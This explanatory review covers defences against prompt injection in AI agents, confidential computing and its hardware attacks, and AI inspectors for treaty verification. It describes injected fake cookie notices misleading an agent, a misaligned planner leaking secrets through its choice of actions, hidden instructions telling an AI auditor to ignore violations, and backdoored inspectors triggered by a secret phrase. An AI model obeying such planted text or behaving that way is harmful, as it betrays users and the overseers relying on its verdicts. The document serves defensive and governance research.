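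FIDES applies bit counting when the planner needs information about untrusted text. For example, a user may want the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if one of three emails contains a request for one. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receives only the answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and names into a sealed variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to be enough for an attack.

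Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) disagree in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, arguing that one bit can be enough to send the planner down a harmful path. They are right about any plan that already contains such a path. For example, if the plan is "If the invoice is genuine, pay it", one false bit is enough to send money to a fraudster.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The researchers adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and tested it by hiding fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The plan already included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake ones and went to the attacker's website. Neither of the two extra checks they tried reliably stopped such attacks.

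### The cost in usefulness

The strongest of these designs block nearly all attacks but also prevent a lot of legitimate work. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. But when there was no attack, FIDES running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent. Many of those tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent. A stronger reasoning model, o1, completed more tasks under the same rules.

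Developers of rival designs report similar drawbacks for CaMeL. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and it cost 5.5 times as much as the rival design for the same usefulness. In *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL took an average of 82 seconds per task, compared with 6 seconds for an unprotected agent. Rivals have an interest in making CaMeL look slow and clumsy, so their agreement that it is very hard to attack successfully is more persuasive than their evidence of its drawbacks.

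Screens are harder to handle than email, because the planner must prepare for things it can't see. In the tests by Foerster and colleagues, plans for computer use averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. The protected agent kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading unprotected one, but only with five attempts at each task. On the first attempt it succeeded 28% of the time. Splitting the work between models does help secrecy, because a company could let an outside provider's model write the plans while a model on its own machines reads the confidential screens.

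Newer designs lose less of the agent's usefulness. Seip and colleagues hide the whole screen from the planner and then uncover only the parts that outsiders can't alter. The system lets a hidden value through if the value matches what it would expect from trusted sources. On one benchmark, their agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the computer-use version of CaMeL, and no attack succeeded. The check works best for values that trusted sources can predict, such as the name of a well-known software package. It would help less with a figure known only inside a rival company.

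*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies reader labels to web browsing. For example, once the agent has looked at a saved card number that only the user and a shop may see, it needs the user's approval to send data anywhere else. In a deliberately severe test, the attacker could dictate the model's output whenever its input included untrusted text. SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. But it relies on website owners to label their pages and treats unlabelled material on a trusted site as public, so a forgotten label could expose a secret.

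All these designs mainly guard against outsiders. Zverev and colleagues explicitly trust the provider, and they trust the model except in what it does after reading untrusted text. A misaligned planner that had seen a secret could signal it through its choice of permitted actions. If outsiders could see which of ten harmless actions it took, each choice could reveal up to 3.3 bits. Costa and colleagues exclude such signals from their guarantee, because preventing them would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

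### The price of an explanation

If two companies accept only a "yes" or "no" from a model about their merger, the answer can leak at most one bit of either company's secrets, so neither has to trust the model to keep them. But executives are unlikely to stake billions on a one-word answer without an explanation. An explanation of 500 tokens could carry about 8,300 bits, enough for 32 encryption keys. A limit of that length offers no meaningful protection from a hostile model, so the companies have to rely on the model's training and on whatever checks its text.

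As a compromise, the model could choose its main reason from a list of 16 reasons, such as debt or legal risk, which would add only four bits to its output. Or the system could send a full explanation only to people who already know the secrets in it. That would work for the regulator's audit, because the company can safely read a detailed report on its own code while the regulator receives one word. In the merger, though, a useful explanation would draw on both companies' books, so neither could let the other read it without trusting the model that wrote it.

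## Can users verify what ran and that the secret was erased?

Two merging companies that let a model read their books need to know that it is the model they chose, that the computer's owner isn't reading the books too, and that none of their data remains afterwards. They need to know this whatever answer they allow the model to give. If the model runs in someone else's data centre, neither company can inspect the computer to check.

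Encryption protects files on a disk and messages in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with special hardware, the trusted execution environments (TEEs) that the NDAI scheme relies on. AMD and Intel both build TEEs into their server processors.

### Checking a computer from a distance

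*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. Cloud companies divide each physical machine among several customers using a program called a hypervisor, which normally has full access to every customer's data. AMD assumes that the hypervisor is hostile. The processor isolates each customer's program in a virtual machine and checks every relevant use of memory, so the hypervisor can't read the data or change it unnoticed.

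The memory chips are outside the processor, so the processor encrypts everything it writes to them and decrypts it when reading it back. A small security processor on the same chip makes a separate key for each virtual machine and never shares it with the hypervisor. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data, though they can still switch the machine off.

The user also needs to know that the right program is inside. Before the program starts, the security processor computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the program. The user sends a challenge, a random number that nobody has used before. The hardware then signs a report, called an attestation, containing the hash, the challenge and a public key that the program made for this session. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the program holds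 the private key that decrypts it.

In symbols, let *m* be the fingerprint, *n* the challenge and *pk* the program's public key. The chip computes

*m* = Hash(program)

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ *pk*)

where *sk* is a signing key that only the chip holds, and ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. The user already knows *e*, the fingerprint of the program they expect, and has the manufacturer's certificate for *vk*, the public key that matches *sk*. They accept the report only if

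Verify(*vk*, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ *pk*, *s*) = true, *m* = *e*, and *n* is the challenge they just sent.

In words, a genuine chip signed the report, the chip loaded the expected program, and the report is new. The user then encrypts the secret with *pk* and sends it.

The report's signature stops the operator from making up a report. Including the public key stops it from forwarding a genuine report and substituting its own key, and including the challenge stops it from reusing an old report. Auditors from the security firm Trail of Bits found that old reports could be reused in Private Processing, Meta's system for running AI on WhatsApp messages, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. Someone who had once extracted a key from a machine could have used the old report to impersonate that machine indefinitely. Meta has since fixed this.

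Tying the report to the right connection is harder than the formula suggests. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of doing it. None prevented an attack in which the user's software verifies a legitimate server but encrypts the data to a malicious one. The protocol checks what software is running, but not where it is running. The flaw affects real products, including Meta's.

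Confidential computing is popular partly because it slows computation much less than full encryption does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) cites a slowdown of under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights on Nvidia's hardware, and almost none for one with 70 billion.

### What the signature leaves open

Attestation proves which program the machine loaded, but not that the program is safe. As Asad and colleagues put it, "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior", so a program with a deliberate back door is measured as accurately as a safe one.

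If the fingerprint covers an AI's weights, the two merging companies can check that the model reading their books is the one they spent weeks testing. But they learn nothing new about how it will behave on a case they didn't test. The chip also takes the fingerprint when the program starts, so the fingerprint won't change if a prompt injection in a document later hijacks the model.

Somebody also has to decide which fingerprints to accept. With a small program, experts can read the source code, turn it into a runnable file themselves and compare fingerprints. This works only if the same source always produces an identical file, which engineers call a reproducible build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that if one party builds the file alone, the others can't be sure that party hasn't added a way to leak their data.

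Verifying which model ran is much harder when the weights are closed. With an open model such as Gemma, each company can compute the fingerprint of the copy it downloaded and tested. Users of a closed model have no copy, and if the developer published a fingerprint, that would only let them check whether the model had changed. An independent auditor could test the model on the developer's premises and publish the fingerprint of what it tested, but users would have to trust the auditor, who would need to return for every new version.

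Developers can also use cryptography to show which model ran. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, showing that those weights produced it. Users don't have to trust a chip, but Allen and colleagues report that a proof takes about a minute for a simple network of 18 million weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions. The proof also wouldn't show whether the developer had trained the model to favour one side.

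### One prompt's route through the system

Suppose a lawyer asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a draft settlement. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a system, still at the research stage, that would handle the request as follows:

1. The lawyer's request is already encrypted when it reaches Anthropic. A first machine, the API server, decrypts it, splits the text into tokens and encrypts it again.
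2. The request goes to the inference server, which runs the model. Most of this server's software changes often and never sees the decrypted text. It passes the request to a small program called the loader, in a separate virtual machine.
3. The loader needs a key to read the request. A security chip has recorded a fingerprint of each stage of the loader's start-up. A separate keyserver checks this record and releases the key only if the loader is running approved code with its debugging features off.
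4. The loader decrypts the request and sends it to the AI chips, which run the model. It accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed.
5. The loader encrypts the summary, which returns to the lawyer through the API server.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the loader contain no secrets, so that everyone can inspect its code while the weights stay encrypted. A lawyer's technical adviser could then check, without seeing Claude's weights, that the loader doesn't copy the settlement. But the loader has the same fingerprint whichever model it loads, so the fingerprint doesn't show which version of Claude wrote the summary.

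In the system as sketched, Anthropic's keyserver does the checking, so the lawyer still relies on Anthropic to approve the right code. Anthropic is exploring keyservers run by other parties, which would remove much of that reliance. The joint report also describes a version in which the user's own software checks the attestation and encrypts the request so that only the enclosure can read it. The API server is another weak point because it handles the settlement in readable form. Anthropic calls the server's security equally important but doesn't describe it.

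Not all of the AI chips fully support confidential computing, which also leaves a gap between the loader and the chips. Anthropic says that until they do, it will rely on the companies that supply its computing power to guard the buildings and the hypervisors. Confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust whoever controls either of these.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, already in use, handles AI tasks too demanding for an iPhone. It differs mainly in making it hard to target a particular user. The outside companies Fastly and Cloudflare relay each request and remove the sender's network address, so an attacker who has compromised one server can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to it. Apple also X-rays circuit boards during manufacture, compares them with reference images, and later re-examines a sample of the servers in use. Shumailov and colleagues imagined a similar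 inspection for their sealed chip.

Google's equivalent, Private AI Compute, runs on AI chips that Google designs. In late 2025, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Google had published a summary of an outside audit but no source code. Apple had published some of its code, but neither Apple nor Meta had fully reproducible builds. Outsiders therefore couldn't confirm that the code they could read was the code on the servers, which Trail of Bits rated a severe problem in Meta's system. Changing a single instruction could be enough to add a back door.

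### Attacks on the hardware

The whole scheme depends on the chip keeping *sk* and the memory keys secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly showed that chips in commercial servers don't always do so.

Several of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, which made such attacks seem a problem only for the very cautious. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out an attack for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack using a device that cost less than 50 euros. Intel (2025) summarised both Battering RAM and WireTap, an earlier attack by the TEE.fail group. The newest of the four is *DDRop*, from September 2026, in which De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues made protected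 machines use out-of-date data by discarding updates to their memory.

| Attack | Equipment and access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Cheap device inside the server | Worked out the contents of some encrypted memory on older Intel servers |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Device under €50 inside the server | Read and changed protected memory on older Intel servers, and broke AMD's protection |
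| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 of parts inside the server, plus control of its software | Stole attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 of parts and a brief visit, plus control of the server's software | Read protected memory on current Intel servers and forged attestations |

Much of the trouble comes from a design compromise. On these servers, the same data stored at the same place in memory looks the same each time the processor encrypts it. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer in one place and updates it every minute, an observer sees only two scrambled values and can tell when the answer changes. Anyone who learns the answer once can read it from then on. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this problem but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The manufacturers gave up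 that safeguard so they could encrypt the terabyte or more that a large server may need.

TEE.fail did the most damage to attestation, because an attacker with the stolen keys can sign anything. In the formula above, the attacker has *sk*, so every check the user makes will pass. Chuang and colleagues ran a chat program for a language model without any protection, and it still passed Nvidia's attestation. A user who checked the report would have found nothing wrong and sent the secret to an ordinary computer. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, points out that a verifier can't know whether a report was signed with a stolen key, so one successful attack can undermine machines that the attacker never touched.

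In DDRop, an attacker can forge a program's fingerprint without stealing a key. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing a back door and replaces its recorded fingerprint with that of a trusted program, and the hardware signs it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers read other customers' memory only in the default mode of Intel's system. The forgery, however, also works in the stricter mode.

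The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. A fix may not be possible for current processors anyway, since Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how the chips encrypt memory.

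This is a reasonable position if the attacker is a remote hacker. *TEE Anchor* (2026) observes that a tightly guarded data centre resists physical attacks better, because somebody has to install the device. Some services now check that a processor is in such a building before they send it secrets. But the cloud company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building as well. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that their model distrusts the company as the hypervisor's operator but trusts it as the building's owner. Customers who fear that the cloud company is dishonest, or that a government could compel it to open a server, therefore get much less protection than the word "confidential" implies.

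Software-only attacks are arguably worse for the manufacturers, because the hardware is meant to stop them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan processors, the first generation to support this form of protection. *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can read and change protected memory on AMD systems, or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD's protected virtual machines through traces left inside the processor.

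Intel's systems can also leak through side channels. The research paper *TDXRay* (2026) examined what a machine's owner can still observe, such as which parts of memory a program uses and when. Intel's reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), says programmers can prevent such leaks by following the company's advice on writing software. The customer's programmers are then responsible for part of the protection the customer expected the product to provide.

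Confidential computing still makes theft harder. An administrator who could once copy a customer's data with a few commands now needs a new flaw or a visit to the server, and many people with access to the machine won't manage either. Whether this is enough depends on the value of the secret and the chance of catching a thief. A DDRop attack may be hard to detect because it can leave the victim's machine running normally, with its attestation unchanged. Under the formula from Stephenson and colleagues, three providers can safely hold a secret worth up to 21 times the penalty for theft if the chance of detecting each breach is 50%, but only 9% of the penalty if the chance is 1%. DDRop also affects both Intel and AMD, so breaches at different providers might not be independent.

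### What an operator can delete

A signature can't prove that no copy of a secret exists anywhere. Users can get the best available evidence of erasure before they send the secret. If attestation shows that only one program can decrypt it, and experts have confirmed that this program never stores it or sends it elsewhere, then the secret should disappear when the program stops. A user could use this to check the statelessness that Shumailov and colleagues require. The check is unreliable if the hardware's protections fail, and it covers only the copies inside the enclosure.

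A typical AI service makes several copies of what a user tells it. The model's context is the simplest to erase, because the operator can clear it when the conversation ends. Many services also keep a cache, a partly processed version of a prompt that saves work if the user asks a follow-up question. Logs record requests for billing, debugging or spotting abuse. Some assistants also save notes about a user to consult in later conversations. If a user deletes the chat in which they mentioned a diagnosis, the assistant may still have a note of it.

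All of these are ordinary stored data, so an operator can find and delete them if its engineers have kept track of where they go. But it may have reasons to keep them. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, which it could do because it stores them. OpenAI has since said it plans to encrypt conversations so that even its staff can't read them, but automated systems would still pass the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of human reviewers. Each referral would create a readable copy outside the enclosure. Meta avoids some of this copying by running its check on the model's output inside protected hardware.

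Encrypted copies can also outlast the deletion. Someone who recorded the traffic between the lawyer and the server could keep it until they found a way to decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of this danger for stolen weights, and it applies equally to prompts. The weaknesses that AI companies disclosed in December 2026 make the danger harder to dismiss. Some secrets, such as an informant's name, will probably still matter in ten years.

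### What stays in the weights

Nobody can delete a secret from a model's weights in the same way, because training spreads traces of the secret across many weights. Models can also repeat their training data word for word. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. ChatGPT had seemed much less prone to this in normal conversation, so its training as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that for about 42% of the first Harry Potter book, the open model Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage correctly.

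A famous novel is an extreme case because it is quoted all over the internet, and models memorise repeated text far more readily. A model is much less likely to reproduce in full a confidential memo that appears once in its training data. But organisations repeat their secrets too, and a project's code name and purpose may appear in hundreds of internal emails. A model trained on those emails could learn to connect the two without memorising any one message.

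"Unlearning" methods are meant to remove such knowledge by training the model further, for example by penalising it for giving the unwanted answers. They are much cheaper than retraining from scratch, and afterwards the model often does fail questions about the forgotten subject. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge was actually gone by retraining "unlearned" models on some of the forgotten facts and then asking about others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge was still there.

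Erased knowledge can return even without an attacker. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this on models trained to forget specific information in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before rounding and 83% after severe rounding. Newer methods may do better, but an owner would want evidence that the secret can't be recovered, and a model's failure to answer questions about it is poor evidence of that.

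This is a serious problem for any government that wants to train a model on classified files. Training inside a TEE would protect the files from the cloud company, but the finished model could still reveal them to its users. Intelligence agencies divide secrets among groups of people who need to know them, and a model's weights don't preserve those divisions. Under the rule that FIDES applies to documents, only people cleared for every training file could use the model, and with thousands of files from many programmes, there might be no such people.

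An agency could instead leave the shared model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights for each programme. Only people cleared for that programme would load them, and when the programme ended, the agency could delete the weights and any backups. Or it could avoid training on secrets and let the model look up documents when it needs them, with ordinary software checking who is asking. The model might understand the material less deeply, but when someone loses their clearance, the agency can stop showing them the files.

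## Could rival states let an AI inspect their secrets?

A state that signs a treaty limiting its weapons or its AI must usually convince a rival that it is complying, but the proof may be among its best-guarded secrets. In principle, an AI inspector could read the state's code or weapons data and report to the rival only whether the state is complying.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest using such inspectors on AI projects. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival that seems close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. A state that makes such threats needs to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs a chatbot, and its spies may not be able to. An AI on the site could analyse the code and commands, then issue a short report or a simple verdict on compliance. Human inspectors would be harder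 to use because they might learn or leak something they shouldn't. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative and don't say how to build the inspector.

Limiting the inspector to a yes-or-no verdict would protect most secrets, but the verdict could still be wrong. The rival might sabotage a harmless data centre after a false report of a violation, or respond too late to a real violation that the inspector missed.

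### The warhead precedent

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 warheads. Inspectors want to confirm that the objects it presents are real warheads, but radiation measurements detailed enough to show this could also reveal the design. One solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement and shows the inspectors only a pass or fail light.

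*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single operation, analyzing a compressed radiation spectrum.

The difficulty is deciding who builds the device. The host (the state under inspection) may fear that a device supplied by the inspectors secretly records the design, while the inspectors may fear that one supplied by the host will pass a lump of lead as genuine. Building it together doesn't fully solve this, because researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing only the trace chemicals in its silicon. The layout stays the same, and even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya quotes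 a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system" and reports that three decades of work produced mutually trusted electronics only for extremely simple tasks.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser and colleagues proposed inspecting warheads without electronics, using detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles. Suppose each detector can hold 1,000 bubbles, and a reference warhead that everyone accepts as genuine would produce 300 in one of them. The host secretly loads that detector with 700 bubbles beforehand and loads the others in the same way. A matching warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform result that reveals nothing about the design. But they have to trust that the reference warhead was genuine, and the method works only for warheads of the same type.

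### China's simulated inspector

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy try to replace the reference warhead with a neural network. In their scheme, a source fires neutrons at the object and splits some of the uranium-235 inside. The neutrons this releases pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has plugged in a secret random pattern. An array of 1,024 bubble detectors records the neutrons that get through. The wall scrambles the image so that the inspectors can't make out the object's shape, and the network uses the scrambled readings to classify the object as a real or fake warhead.

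A Chinese team tested its AI warhead inspector only in computer simulations, although the headline of The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) suggests a finished machine. The simulated warhead had a 12-kilogram core of highly enriched uranium. In one fake, the team removed 4 kilograms of the uranium, and in another it cut the enrichment from about 96% to 49%. Both fakes produced visibly weaker signals, and a real cheat would probably choose a subtler fake. The paper gives no figure for how often the AI was right.

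The network also has to classify loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if they have the right mass and enrichment. Lyu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network doesn't depend on secret design details. But a state could then hand over spare uranium for dismantling and keep the warhead.

The scheme borrows the idea of repeating a random challenge from zero-knowledge proofs. Someone who can only guess the answer to a yes-or-no challenge has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing 16 rounds. Those odds hold only if each round gives the cheat a fresh chance of failing. If the network consistently mistakes a certain fake for a warhead, it may do so in all 16 rounds. Repetition could also weaken the secrecy, because averaging the readings from many random walls might reveal some of the object's shape. Lyu and colleagues report no test of this.

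Even so, this division of labour is sensible because the plastic wall protects the design before any computer receives the data. A back door in the network's computer would therefore expose much less. The inspectors still have to trust the network to do its main job, which is to give correct answers.

### Inspecting a rival's data centre

Cankaya's draft applies similar thinking to AI. Suppose two states agree to run only models on an approved list, and never to use them for fraud or covert influence campaigns. Each fears that the other will cheat, and that the inspectors will steal its models and its customers' data. The proposed system would work as follows:

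1. Network taps in the host's data centre copy everything that passes between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They send both states only hashes, the short fingerprints that also identify programs in attestation. The host keeps the original data or a way to reproduce it.
2. The host lists what the servers were doing and which hashes belong to which task. It could lie in this list, but it can't alter the data later without changing the hashes.
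3. The inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The host must enter the matching data into a small, guarded group of computers in its own building, with no connection to any outside network except tightly controlled links for challenges and verdicts.
4. These computers check the data against the hashes, then run the declared model again on the same input. If the host used a different model, the output shouldn't match.
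5. Software screens the task for forbidden uses.
6. The computers compare verdicts and release a message in an agreed format only if they match. If they find no violation, the message may contain nothing but the hashes that the inspecting state asked about.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for the taps. Cankaya wants to avoid any digital chip that both states have to trust. The sealed room contains at least three clusters of computers, and the host, the inspecting state and a third party each trust a different one. If the host has sabotaged its own cluster, that cluster's output should not match the output of the other two. The host sees a copy of everything that leaves the room, so it can stop a message from the inspecting state's cluster that contains secrets.

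The parts that both sides must trust are much simpler. One is a splitter, made of fused strands of glass, that duplicates a light signal and can be checked by an inspector with a microscope. Others let data travel in only one direction. These parts are a better basis for an agreement between hostile states than a commercial TEE, which each side might suspect the other of compromising.

The inspecting state may not trust even its own fast AI chips, because they are too complex to check thoroughly. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple device that gives such a chip the input but not the output the host claims, so a sabotaged chip can't simply copy the expected answer. Re-running a model exactly is also hard, because AI chips round numbers, and doing the same sums in a different order can change the result. The host therefore has to record details such as the type of chip, the software version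 and how many requests the chip handled together.

### How many records to check

Inspectors don't need to check everything. Suppose a data centre produces a million records and 300 of them are violations. If the inspectors check a random 1% of the records, they have a 99% chance of missing any particular violation. Their chance of missing all 300 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. In general, if they check a fraction *f* of the records and there are *v* violations, the chance of catching at least one is approximately

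1 − (1 − *f*)^*v*.

| Violations among the records | Chance of catching at least one by checking 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 26% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works well against a large programme of cheating but is likely to miss a single grave act. A secret training run would probably leave many suspicious records, but a request for help designing a biological weapon might leave only one.

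The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every violation it checks. If it recognises each one with an independent probability *r*, the chance of detecting at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)^*v*. When *r* is one half, the 95% in the example falls to 78%, and the inspecting state can offset this by checking twice as many records. But if the host can disguise violations so that the inspector always misses them, *r* is zero and checking more records does not help.

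Even very good checks can miss a lot of cheating. Cankaya considers eventually replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, and estimates the computing needed for a system of 200,000 AI chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. With a fairly small model, 100 extra chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If all the proofs passed, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests were violations, but that would still allow nearly 5 million violations a day.

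Cankaya argues that inspectors don't have to make cheating impossible, because a state that wants to stay in the treaty also wants to avoid getting caught. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm from getting caught is greater than the expected gain. This argument is good when the treaty limits ordinary AI services, but much weaker when cheating could bring the kind of military dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, since a state that expected to gain such dominance might not care much about getting caught.

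### Which parts need an AI

The system could answer some of the most important questions without AI judgement. Ordinary software can check whether a model is on the approved list by comparing weights and outputs exactly. If a treaty contained only rules that software could check this way, the states would be relying on the taps, the sealed room and the guards, and the only AI involved would be the one under inspection.

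Other rules require judgement. A thousand friendly messages to voters could be a covert influence campaign or an ordinary election campaign, and the difference may depend on who is paying. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* deliberately does not address whether declared work is allowed. Cankaya would have inspection software, possibly including AI agents, decide that.

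*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype of such an agent, developed at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An AI auditor examines private code inside a TEE and answers each question with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It is limited to 40 questions, so it can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron tested it on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as secret, and asked, for example, whether the code implemented the system in the paper. The auditor could distinguish a paper's own code from that of an unrelated project.

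That is a useful ability, but the people who wrote the papers weren't trying to fool it. The prototype also sends material to an outside company's model, such as Gemini or GPT, for difficult reasoning, which no government would allow with its weapons code. Rowstron describes a version that keeps everything inside the TEE, but it uses smaller models, which would probably be easier to fool.

### Fooling the inspector

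A host could hide an instruction in its code telling the AI auditor to ignore violations. Rowstron concedes that the auditor has to read the files to do its job well, so it can't avoid such instructions without doing that job less well. The system keeps a signed record of exactly which files the auditor read, so the host can't later deny having planted the instruction.

The auditor encrypts its detailed log so that only the host can read it. The log might deter a company, because a court could order the company to hand over the key. It would be less useful between states, because no court can reliably compel a nuclear power to do so.

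Cankaya's design handles this problem better because the inspecting state can demand old data again and examine it with newer software, as long as the host is required to keep it. To be confident of escaping detection, a cheating state would have to fool software that doesn't exist yet. This wouldn't stop a violation that did its damage immediately, but it could deter a programme that had to stay secret for years.

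The host could also do the forbidden work in a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. Taps would record nothing there, and the sampling formula covers only the records the inspectors have. States would still need satellites, spies and data on electricity use to look for hidden sites.

### Who supplies the inspector?

Developers could also train an AI inspector to give false verdicts. If an American company trained it, China might suspect that the company had taught it to find violations in Chinese data centres and overlook them in American ones. The inspector might pass every test and change its verdict only when its input contained a secret phrase. Cankaya lists detecting such back doors as an unsolved problem.

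Running the inspector on three clusters protects the states against a sabotaged chip, but if all three run the same biased model, they will give the same biased verdict. Each state could instead bring its own model. The host's model might then find the host innocent every time, and since the system releases a verdict only when the clusters agree, the host could block any accusation. In Cankaya's system, disagreement is grounds for an investigation, so the host couldn't do this unnoticed. But diplomats would then have to decide whether the host was guilty, which they had hoped to leave to the AI.

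### False alarms

Honest hosts will sometimes fail the inspection too. If an inspector checks 10,000 records and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will report about ten violations by a host that has committed none. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of tasks a day, so even a one-in-a-million error rate could produce several false alarms a day.

The system could ignore isolated alarms, but then a cheat could pass off real violations as malfunctions. The draft proposes that the states first test the system to learn which errors are common. They would also agree in advance on steps that reveal progressively more about a suspicious record until they can tell an error from cheating. This makes sense, but the single signal is then only the start of the process. An innocent state might have to reveal a secret to clear itself, and a rival could exploit this by raising false suspicions.

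Even a failed inspection can leak information. A malicious computer belonging to the inspecting state could send out one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer, which would make the clusters disagree and prevent a verdict. Cankaya therefore proposes that the states agree on a maximum number of such faults.

### What states could verify now

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assess which agreements states could verify today and which they could after five years of serious effort. They assume the task will be difficult, partly because a state could train a large model across many small data centres.

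| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

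Harack and colleagues think regulating data centres would require new monitoring hardware. In one of their schemes, all sides also verify a separate data centre, where they could run checks on private data. Building one such site would be easier than putting a sealed room in every data centre, but the host would have to send its secrets there. Cankaya would rather the secrets not leave the host's building, even in encrypted form.

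Cankaya hopes to install a system within weeks or months, using mostly existing parts, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. That seems optimistic, because nobody has yet built a hardwired version of the device that would remove hidden signals from network traffic. The draft also does not settle how to power the taps or install them securely, and it describes its own analysis of possible attackers as under-developed.

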